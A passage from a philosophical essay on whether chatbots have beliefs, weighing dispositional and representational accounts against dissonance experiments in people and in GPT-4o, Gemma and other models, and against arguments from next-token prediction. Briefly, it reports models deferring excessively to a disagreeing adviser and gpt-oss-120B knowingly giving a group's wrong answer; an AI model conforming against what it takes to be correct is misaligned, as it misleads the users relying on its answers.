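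The difference matters for a chatbot that gives the right date for a battle when asked directly but a wrong one when asked to write a story about it. A dispositionalist can describe exactly when the chatbot gets the date right and call this an in-between case of belief. A representationalist would ask whether the chatbot has stored one date that it sometimes fails to retrieve, two dates that different prompts bring out, or no date at all. A developer trying to correct the error might need to know which of these is true.

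### Whether a disposition can cause an action

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the demand for explanation furthest in their argument from causation. Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge, and the obvious reading is that her belief helped cause her action. But a disposition doesn't cause anything by itself. A fragile glass can sit on a shelf for years and break only when something hits it. Likewise, they say, a disposition to go to the kitchen won't make Cynthia get up until some mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a representation.

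A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the bonds between molecules underlie the fragility of glass. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this underlying thing cannot be a type of brain state, because no area or kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief. If it is a psychological state, they see no serious candidate except a mental representation, and a dispositionalist who accepts that has accepted their explanation. Schwitzgebel was once willing to identify believing with an underlying state, as long as the laws of nature guaranteed that the state and the dispositions always occurred together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no neural state will meet this condition.

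They also argue that dispositionalists cannot simply deny that beliefs are causes. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will infer that the match is off. In this inference, two beliefs cause a third. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to infer as part of believing, so he seems to need beliefs that cause other beliefs.

Schwitzgebel replies that the word "because" need not imply an inner cause. We say that the glass broke because it was fragile, which explains something even though fragility is a disposition. We also say that the slope of a curve increases because the equation is exponential, though nothing causes anything there. So people can say that Cynthia went to the kitchen because of what she believed without claiming that an inner state caused her to go. There may still be a mechanism inside her, and in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs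 That P* he allows that it might even be a language of thought.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that dispositions can explain in a limited way. Knowing that glass is fragile helps us see why nobody builds cars out of it, and knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But neither explains step by step how a particular result came about, and they want an account of belief to do that. In their view, our account of what beliefs are should include whatever figures in the best explanation of how they work.

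The two sides therefore disagree about whether what explains the pattern must also be the belief. Schwitzgebel can accept every detail of a causal story about Cynthia's memory and say that it explains why she has the dispositions that make up her belief. A representationalist would say that the same story describes her belief causing those dispositions. Suppose researchers changed a chatbot's activations along one direction and it began to answer as if Rome were the capital of France. A representationalist might say that they had altered a belief directly, if the activations played the right role. A dispositionalist would ask how far the change extended. If the chatbot also planned train journeys to Rome and gave Rome as the site of the French parliament, the researchers might have changed what it believed*. If only the answer to one question changed, they would have altered a single disposition,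 which is much less than a belief.

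## Psychological experiments on people, and the same effects in chatbots

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that an account of belief should include whatever best explains how beliefs work. If they are right, experiments on people can help decide what belief is. They cite some experiments to show that beliefs have parts, arranged rather like words in a sentence, and others to show that beliefs change according to laws that nobody would guess from everyday talk. Researchers have since looked for some of these effects in chatbots.

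### Sorting cards and unconscious inference

In a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s, people who had to find the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts were slower and made more mistakes than people who had to find the spades and clubs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to how people represent the task. Someone looking for spades and clubs sees a spade, classifies it as a spade, and has a match. Someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts probably also classifies it as a spade, but then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart.

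Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that dispositionalists cannot explain the difference in sorting speed, because a disposition to pick out the spades and clubs seems to be the same as a disposition to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. A dispositionalist could say that one belief about the task includes a tendency to sort quickly and the other a tendency to sort slowly. They reply that this only restates the result without explaining where the tendencies come from.

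Schwitzgebel doesn't have to treat the two beliefs as the same, since people who hold them would also describe the task differently. He can accept that a mental representation explains the difference in speed. The experiment is good evidence that people represent instructions in a form that includes something like the word "not", but it doesn't show that believing consists in having such a representation.

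In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flash a 3 too briefly for them to see it consciously, and people respond faster to an 8. But flashing an 8 does not speed up responses to a 3. One might expect a simple association to work in both directions, whereas the inference is valid only from 3 to 8. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that the mind automatically applies a rule to any representations of the form "P" and "if P then Q", whatever they are about. They say that a dispositionalist cannot give this explanation because dispositions have no parts for such a rule to act on.

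This result is less decisive than it looks. Reading the sentence might create an association that runs only from 3 to 8, which would produce the same asymmetry without any rule. People may also suppose the sentence is true only for the sake of the task. If so, the experiment is evidence about reasoning in general, and we would need a further argument to connect it to belief.

### Dissonance and the laws of belief

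In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and that they change something to get rid of it. He called this cognitive dissonance. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving rows of pegs a quarter turn. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

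The students paid 1 dollar liked the tasks more than those paid 20 dollars, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people like things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by what the students believed about themselves. Those paid 20 dollars knew they had lied, but they had a good reason. Those paid 1 dollar had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They resolved the conflict, without realising it, by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun, in which case they had not lied.

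Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the same idea to one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. A mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels dread when he comes home late with red eyes, and she loudly criticises a friend whose child smokes it. Schwitzgebel describes this as a familiar pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that dissonance explains the criticism. On their account, the mother believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, thinking about the friend's child activates both beliefs, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning somebody else.

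They say that a dispositionalist can only describe such changes. Before the lie, a student tended to complain about the pegs, and afterwards tended to recommend them. We could not predict from the pattern for finding a task boring that 1 dollar would alter it more than 20 would.

But dispositions can change in surprising and lawlike ways too. Copper wire gets harder when it is bent repeatedly, because defects build up in its crystals. Hardness might still be nothing more than a tendency to resist denting. Similarly, a dispositionalist can accept that hidden conflicts between representations change what people are disposed to do. The disagreement over whether the thing that explains the dispositions is the belief would remain.

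Dissonance also seems to affect choices between things of similar value. In one version of the experiment, people rank twelve albums, then choose between the sixth and the seventh to take home. When they rank all twelve again, the chosen album tends to move up and the rejected one down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that this happens only when people don't remember their first ranking, and that it is especially strong in people with amnesia, who cannot form new conscious memories. This matters to their argument because it suggests that choosing changes something stored in the mind. People who remembered their choice might just be trying to look consistent with it, but people with amnesia don't remember it. Dispositionalists can say that the person now has a stronger tendency to prefer the album but, according to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, can't explain why choosing it had this effect.

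In the sleeper effect, a claim that people first rejected because of its source later becomes more believable to them. Someone who reads in a tabloid that Barack Obama is a Muslim, for example, may dismiss the claim but find it more credible weeks later. On the representational explanation, the claim stays in memory while its link to the unreliable source weakens, so the person loses the reason for doubting it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear why a disposition should grow stronger when nothing has exercised it. They are right that the dispositional account does not by itself predict the effect. But this isn't a good general objection, since some dispositions do grow stronger without exercise, as when a rubber band becomes more brittle in a drawer without anyone stretching it.

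Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw a provisional list of laws from research of this kind. People acquire beliefs automatically, so considering a claim can be enough to start them believing it, even if they don't consciously endorse it. Evidence against a belief makes them uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the most rational. Beliefs get stronger over time if nothing disturbs them, and stronger still if people keep thinking about them. Each use of a belief also makes it easier to use again. As psychofunctionalists, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think obeying such laws is part of what makes a state a belief. The experiments therefore matter more to their account than to that of a representationalist who takes the causal role of belief from common sense.

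### How the human evidence has held up

Some of the best-known evidence for dissonance has become less convincing. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. "Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own attitudes, as Festinger and Carlsmith did. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after being told the choice was theirs, some wrote one with little apparent choice, and others wrote a neutral essay.

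Dissonance theory predicts that free choice will increase the change in attitude, because people who had no choice have an excuse for what they wrote. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had a choice and people who didn't. However, people who had argued against their own views did end up more favourable to the position they had defended than people who had written a neutral essay. Perhaps people partly persuade themselves while looking for arguments, which would not require discomfort. The replication varied choice rather than payment, so it doesn't directly test the 1959 result, though both experiments rely on the idea that people change their attitudes when they lack an excuse for what they did.

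Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that people who believe something very strongly may believe it even more after seeing evidence against it. They cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter describe a small group in the American Midwest that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the members became more committed and began to seek converts. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that this account is false. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date of the flood and soon broke up after it, and that its leader recanted. He also found that the researchers who had secretly joined the group influenced what it did.

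The experiments with rankings have a different weakness, which Keith Chen and Jane Risen identified in 2010. Suppose someone slightly prefers one album to another but, by chance, ranks it seventh and the other sixth. They will probably choose the album they prefer and rank it higher the next time, even though their preference hasn't changed. Later experiments that controlled for this still found that choosing changes preferences, but the original study of people with amnesia did not control for it.

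The sleeper effect has more support, though it seems to need particular conditions, such as learning that a source is unreliable only after reading its claims. None of these problems affects the card-sorting result, so the evidence that people think with structured representations is stronger than the evidence for the laws of dissonance. This makes little difference to a representationalist in general, but a psychofunctionalist has to revise the list of laws, because nobody will conclude that people have no beliefs if they turn out not to obey one of them.

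### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The first prominent test of dissonance in a chatbot used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. They told it that it could choose which side to argue for, but that one side would be more useful. After each essay, they announced an unrelated task and asked for GPT-4o's "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia.

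GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after writing an essay praising him and much lower after writing one criticising him. Psychologists usually measure such differences with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and generally call 0.8 large. Here *d* was 3.8 between the two kinds of essay. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) reports a difference of 1.5 points in the rating of Putin's leadership.

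Lehr and colleagues saw that this might not be caused by dissonance. A language model predicts text from the text before it, and more praise tends to follow praise. So they ran 900 more conversations, in which they either gave GPT-4o the same apparent choice or ordered it to write one of the essays. They reasoned that if only the essay mattered, the choice should make no difference.

Having a choice widened the gap between the ratings after the two kinds of essay from 1.76 to 2.32 standard deviations, measured across all the conversations. To check whether GPT-4o had just written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for Claude's ratings hardly changed the result. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they added that it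 probably mimics the human pattern and that the result is not evidence of consciousness.

About three quarters of the gap appeared even without any choice, so most of the effect came from the essay itself. GPT-4o's ratings also moved away from the control group's by similar amounts in both directions, which is odd if dissonance was responsible. If GPT-4o already had an opinion of Putin, at most one of the essays went against it, and writing the other should have caused no conflict. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, a rival to dissonance theory, explains this better. Bem thought that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as others learn them, so someone who freely praises a politician infers that they have a favourable opinion of that politician. This theory doesn't require discomfort, and it would fit a system that reads its own earlier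 words in a transcript.

GPT-4o was also more sensitive to choice than the people in the 39 laboratories, who showed no significant effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues describe the human finding as well replicated, but this was the largest test so far, and GPT-4o's behavior was closer to the textbook account than to the behavior of the people tested. That is easier to explain if the model absorbed the textbook account, or the common assumption in human writing that people stand by what they choose, than if chatbots and people share a law of belief.

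Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that GPT-4o responds to an essay regardless of who wrote it. They repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay. They tested this in the chat interface, through OpenAI's programming interface, and by putting the whole exchange in a single message with each part labelled by writer. In all three setups, the ratings followed the position the essay argued for. A person who reads somebody else's essay has done nothing that needs justifying, so dissonance cannot explain the effect when the user supplied the essay.

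This strongly suggests that the first study did not show dissonance. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying. They argue that the effect of choice needs no special explanation, because small changes in wording often have large and strange effects on a model's output. That is a fair worry, since an order differs from a polite request in tone as well as in how much choice it offers. Varying the wording of both instructions would show whether choice itself matters. They also say that the context window is not a rival explanation, because every effect in a language model works through it. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which features of the text the model responds to, just as knowing that people think with neurons doesn't tell us why 1 dollar changed more minds than 20. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny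 having treated GPT-4o as a person and offer new data that they say refute the critics' evidence.

### A model that can see its own answer

Researchers at Google DeepMind found clearer evidence that a model can treat its own words differently from another model's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller models. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a named city. Once it had answered, they told it what another model had said and how often that model was right, then asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or say nothing.

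They sometimes left Gemma's first answer in the transcript and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the first one, and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, these figures rose to 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident in it, as measured by the probability it assigned to each option. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias. *Kernels of Selfhood* measured attitudes after an essay full of arguments, whereas here the visible answer was a single letter, which gave Gemma no new information about the city.

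This design avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found in the human experiments. Gemma makes the first choice in the same way whether or not the researchers later hide it, so the difference can't come from what the choice reveals about its preferences. To see whether Gemma was merely copying the answer it was shown, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and swapped its correct answer for the wrong one. It abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but its own visible answer only 8.8 per cent of the time. To see whether Gemma gives more weight to text in the conversation than to what it learned in training, they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the conversation. The bias was about as large as before.

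In a further test, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. So what a model is told about the source of an answer can affect how often it changes that answer. This is compatible with what Cummins and colleagues found, because a whole essay praising Putin contains plenty to influence a model, whoever wrote it, while a bare "b" conveys little except that somebody chose it.

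The bias is probably not unique to Gemma. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering) also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* describes tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from research on people, and reports that models may favour their earlier choices when recalling or evaluating the options.

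Gemma differs in an important way from the people who re-ranked their albums. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum claim that the effect in people is strongest among those who cannot remember what they did, whereas the effect in Gemma depends on a visible record of the choice. If they are right, choosing changes a person's stored attitude, while in Gemma only the transcript changes and the weights stay the same. A superficialist may not mind this difference, since Gemma's tendency to stick to an answer is real for as long as the conversation lasts. A psychofunctionalist has more reason to doubt that the two effects follow the same law.

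Gemma also reacted to disagreement differently from the way people are supposed to. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

Gemma should keep its answer in this example. But when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes's rule. Here, a fall that large would leave its confidence at about 37 per cent, so Gemma would switch answers. Gemma often switched even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 10 per cent too far.

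According to the list of laws, people find evidence against a belief unpleasant and protect the belief by avoiding the evidence or explaining it away. Gemma seems to have the opposite tendency. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, but note that this wouldn't explain why Gemma gives so little extra weight to agreement. However, *Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026), which gave four models conflicting evidence about 12 health claims, found limits to how far models can be persuaded. The evidence persuaded some models more easily than others, but it had almost no effect on any of them when the claim was clearly false. In that study, "dissonance" means conflict between a model's view and new information, not between an attitude and something the model has done.

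### Learning the pattern from human text

A language model's training data contains many descriptions of famous experiments, including their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by repeating five of these experiments, though not the dissonance experiments. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people said which of several lines matched another in length after actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. About a third of responses went along with the actors. Bose ran a text version, sometimes telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment and sometimes that it was doing an ordinary group task.

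Without the label, none of the three models conformed much. With the label, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the group's wrong answer 83.3 per cent of the time, while the other two still didn't conform much. In some of these replies, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, its rate with the label fell to 39.2 per cent. The model may have recognised the experiment and produced the famous result, but Bose notes that the word "conformity" could also have worked as an instruction.

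Telling gpt-oss-120B what was being tested, however, made no difference to anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence an estimate. Anchoring was absent when the model had learned the relevant facts, and almost total when the quantities were invented and the arbitrary number was the only clue. The model showed no sunk-cost effect, which is people's tendency to continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. So the model does not show every human bias, and when it does behave like a person, the reason may differ from one experiment to another.

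Lehr and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4o that they were studying dissonance, so their result is of a slightly different kind from the conformity result. But offering a free choice, with a hint that one essay would be more useful, is standard in dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o may have recognised this setup. Or it may have learned the more general pattern that people who volunteer to defend something in writing usually speak well of it afterwards.

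To a dispositionalist, the origin of the pattern doesn't matter. People also learn habits of self-justification from one another, and their dispositions are still real. But the Putin result is a problem for the claim that GPT-4o believes Putin is a bad leader. The dispositional pattern for that belief includes giving a similar verdict after writing an essay on request, especially when told to disregard the essay. The more GPT-4o's rating depends on the last thing it wrote, the less well it fits that pattern. On a superficial account, a human-like effect can therefore count against belief, as it would in a person whose opinions shifted as much. A liberal dispositionalist would also want to know whether GPT-4o felt any discomfort, which the ratings can't show.

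A psychofunctionalist cares more about what produces the pattern. According to the law of dissonance, a conflict between two beliefs causes discomfort, which makes the person change one of them. The rating of Putin tests only the last step. A model that predicts what a person would write next could reproduce that step without the others. To show that the law applies to a model, researchers would have to find an internal state that plays the same causal role as discomfort. That state should appear when beliefs conflict, lead the model to make whichever change is easiest, and weaken when the model has an excuse.

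Some of the other laws hardly apply to chatbots. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what it retains from training does not grow stronger while nobody is using the chatbot. A strict psychofunctionalist might conclude that chatbots have no beliefs, but we would surely still attribute beliefs to a person whose beliefs never grew stronger with time. Psychofunctionalists therefore need to say which laws are essential to belief and which just describe how it works in people. Representationalists who are not psychofunctionalists can ignore most of this and say that a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France if it stores a representation with that content and uses it in the right way, whether or not it ever justifies its own choices.

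### A program that follows Festinger's theory

Researchers can also write the missing steps into a program. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to play participants in three classic experiments, including the one with the boring task. When Gemma 2 simply played the part, its attitudes didn't change in any of the three. The researchers then built versions that follow a psychological theory by working through a fixed series of questions before each action.

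The version based on Festinger's theory first writes a summary of the character's situation. In one example, Priya has spent half an hour turning pegs, and the experimenter offers her 5 dollars to tell the next participant, Bob, that it was enjoyable. The program then lists several of the character's attitudes and beliefs and checks whether any conflict with each other or with what the character is doing. If it finds a serious conflict, it records that the character feels discomfort. It writes three ways to resolve the conflict, selects the most plausible one for that character, and stores it as a memory that can affect what the character does later.

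This program reproduced the human results. So did a second based on Bem's theory, which leaves out discomfort, and a third in which only threats to a person's self-image cause conflict. All three needed careful adjustment by hand. Early on, for example, Matyas and colleagues had every character wait in a café before the experiment, which created extra conflicts for characters who disliked cafés. Since three different mechanisms can produce the same change in attitude, the change alone is not enough to identify which mechanism caused it, in a chatbot or in a person.

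The Festinger program is a hard case for psychofunctionalists. It has explicit sentences that serve as Priya's beliefs, and these change roughly as the law of dissonance requires. If obeying the laws of belief is enough for belief, Priya meets at least part of the standard, though only because the researchers programmed this in. A psychofunctionalist could answer that a note that she is uncomfortable is not discomfort, but would then have to explain what discomfort does that the note doesn't. A dispositionalist would check whether Priya still treats the pegs as fun when she plans her week, or when someone offers her another hour with them without pay.

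## Arguments from how chatbots are built

Matyas and colleagues had to write Festinger's theory into their program step by step, but nobody writes anything like it into an ordinary chatbot. Developers train a network to predict the next token and then fine-tune it. Some people think this training process alone shows that chatbots have no beliefs. If they are right, we can settle whether chatbots have beliefs without testing how they behave or looking inside them.

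### Predicting the next token

The simplest argument against attributing beliefs to chatbots is that they just predict text. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who calls a language model "just a statistical algorithm", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares such systems to autocomplete. On this view, prediction explains everything a chatbot says, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain.

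Shanahan (2022) argues more carefully in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separating the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to text, from the whole system that developers build around it. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and it answers "Burundi". Shanahan says that the question put to the bare model is really which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first kind of knowledge to knowing that "little" tends to follow "twinkle, twinkle", where there is no further fact to know.

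The comparison shows that these are two kinds of knowledge, but a model might have both. Someone guessing the next word in an atlas, for example, would use their knowledge of geography. Shanahan accepts that training may produce complicated mechanisms inside a model, and that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But he thinks these mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, because a bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against.

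Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. For a simple question-answering program, his answer is no, because he argues that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. People can do this by looking, asking somebody, consulting a book or arguing with a friend. He does not favour any particular philosophical account of belief, and he allows that some future system based on a language model might have beliefs.

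The case for belief therefore depends heavily on what developers connect to the model. Shanahan finds talk of belief more tempting for a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects itself. He is wary of attributing beliefs to models that accept images, since one might report a dog only because the picture contains a kennel. He also discusses SayCan, a robot that used language for little besides selecting actions. A language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module judged whether the robot could carry them out.

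Chatbots have changed since then. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that write programs, test them and try something else when a plan fails. An agent that gets an unexpected error message and looks for the bug is responding to evidence that it did not write itself. It still differs from people, who learn language while living among other speakers, and Shanahan thinks this difference matters too. But it isn't obvious why a system that can already correct itself would also need to have learned language that way.

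A related worry is that a chatbot cannot change its mind, because its weights stay fixed after training. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people ought to give up a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. It follows that a being that cannot change its mind has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a chatbot can change its mind during a conversation, because it can use new information in the context window. It loses this information when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

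The comparison with forgetting is not very convincing. Someone who learns they were wrong about Burundi will usually remember the correction for a while and apply it elsewhere, whereas a chatbot without a separate memory may repeat the mistake in its next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that Helton's argument might rule out lasting beliefs in chatbots, though not beliefs that are active during a conversation. That would be a large concession, since most human beliefs, such as Cynthia's about the beer, last while the person is thinking about something else.

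### Three levels of description

None of this answers the simpler argument that prediction already explains what chatbots do, so beliefs have nothing left to explain. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just that. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

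A sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains what chatbots do. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "what chatbots do" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that chatbots understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. But the sceptic could avoid both problems by describing the output neutrally, as strings of text, and arguing that we shouldn't posit beliefs if we can explain the strings without them.

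The sceptic's phrase "predicting the next token" describes what developers trained the model to do, but reveals little about how the model does it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training objective that the trained model does nothing else. The inference also leaves out fine-tuning, which optimises a model for other things. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing some physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook.

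Shevlin's reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can describe almost any complex information-processing system at three levels. The computational level says what the system is for, the algorithmic level says what steps it follows, and the implementational level says how something physical carries out those steps. Shevlin's example is how people detect temperature:

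- At the computational level, the system monitors whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold.
- At the algorithmic level, it compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and combines them into a continuous estimate of skin temperature.
- At the implementational level, neurons in the skin send signals through the spinal cord and the thalamus to areas of the cortex.

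All three descriptions can be true at once, and we can still say that Cynthia opened the window because she believed the room was too hot. For a chatbot, Shevlin places next-token prediction at the computational level and the multiplication of matrices (large grids of numbers) at the algorithmic level. The chips that do the arithmetic would belong to the implementational level. If a complete description at these levels ruled out beliefs, neuroscience would eventually rule them out in people too.

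This removes an objection to attributing beliefs to chatbots, but doesn't give a reason to attribute them. A thermostat also has a purpose, a rule for comparing the temperature with a setting, and parts that carry out the rule. Most of us would still say only figuratively that it believes the room is cold. We can't use Marr's levels to decide when a psychological description is worth adding. Shevlin accepts this, and says he is opposing only one common strategy for denying that chatbots have minds.

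He also thinks that facts about training can weaken some evidence. People often write about what they think and feel, so a model trained on their writing should produce sentences beginning "I believe", whether or not it believes anything. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude ran a small vending business and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A chatbot's statements about its own mind are therefore weak evidence. This objection has less force when a chatbot uses a fact about Burundi to plan a route. Training explains that behavior too, but perhaps by explaining how the model acquired the information.

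### Concepts that depend on mechanism

Shevlin thinks the "just" argument is right that some mental concepts depend on how a mind works as well as on what it can do. About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning that they report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that most people do by picturing things, such as judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. They are slower at this but more accurate. We say that they do the task without mental imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, and there is evidence that they make less use of the brain's visual networks.

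Shevlin calls a concept "deep" if it depends on a particular mechanism, as mental imagery does, and "shallow" if it is fairly indifferent to mechanism. He considers nausea deep because it is tied to particular bodily functions and brain networks, so we shouldn't expect to find it in a machine unless the machine closely copied them. Boredom and fatigue seem shallower to him, and he counts belief and desire as shallow too. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes eating meat is wrong without needing to know anything about her brain, though we may withdraw this if we learn that she is only trying to impress somebody. This view of belief is a superficial account.

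People with aphantasia differ from others both in what they experience and in how their brains do the task, so the example is less clear than it looks. We may deny that they have mental imagery simply because they say they see nothing. If someone reported vivid images but made no use of the visual networks, many of us would probably say that this person had mental imagery, produced in a strange way. If so, the concept depends more on experience than on mechanism, and the same may be true of nausea. Shevlin would then have to show that belief, by contrast, doesn't depend on experience, which a liberal dispositionalist denies.

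A representationalist can also object that how we recognise something doesn't determine what it is. We recognise measles by its rash, but measles is a viral infection. Shevlin's claim is mainly about everyday concepts, and he largely accepts that these are a poor guide to what AI systems can do. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, and this difference in usage isn't evidence about fluid mechanics. He thinks everyday concepts are worth studying anyway, because someone who asks whether an AI companion understands them won't be satisfied with a technical report on its architecture.

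### What each account asks of a chatbot

Accounts of belief differ in how far a chatbot's design can settle whether it has beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go through the main accounts in order of how much each requires of a believer's internal structure. They focus mainly on language agents, which combine a language model with written memories and plans, but the same requirements apply to chatbots.

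| Account | What a chatbot would need | What its design settles |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism, and dispositionalism without feelings | The right pattern of responses, however it produces them | Very little, apart from which responses are possible |
| Liberal dispositionalism | The same pattern, plus dispositions to feel | That it cannot fully believe, if its design rules out consciousness |
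| Fodor's representationalism | Sentence-like representations that play the causal role of beliefs | Little, since training might produce them even though nobody builds them in |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that obey the laws of human belief | A good deal, since fixed weights already conflict with some of the proposed laws |

Even the account in the first row requires more than correct answers. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, people who believe something tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. A chatbot would therefore need something like desires, such as a steady tendency to try to help the user. It would not need a body. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason to deny that a person whose whole life consisted of reading and writing text could have beliefs.

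Fodor required beliefs to be states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit commonsense generalisations about belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents clearly meet these conditions. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a memory file written in English. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

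However, the sentences in the file affect what an agent does only because a language model processes them, and the model already has information about parties that is not in the file. An ordinary chatbot's information about Paris is in its weights, which contain no English sentences, so a representationalist has to ask what happens inside the model.

Fodor also held that thoughts have reusable parts, so that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain this ability or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols. They meant this as a criticism of networks as a theory of the mind, but the second possibility would support the view that chatbots have beliefs, because a network that implemented a language of thought would have the structure that Fodor requires. Millière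 and Buckner report that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn to keep track of variables in simple programs whatever the variables stand for. Philosophers still dispute whether this amounts to a language of thought, but the result makes it hard to rule one out from the architecture alone.

Chatbots are least likely to count as believers under psychofunctionalism. Shevlin thinks it unlikely that they share the quirks on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list of laws. Critics have long called the account chauvinistic, because it could exclude any mind that works differently from ours.

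### Belief without consciousness

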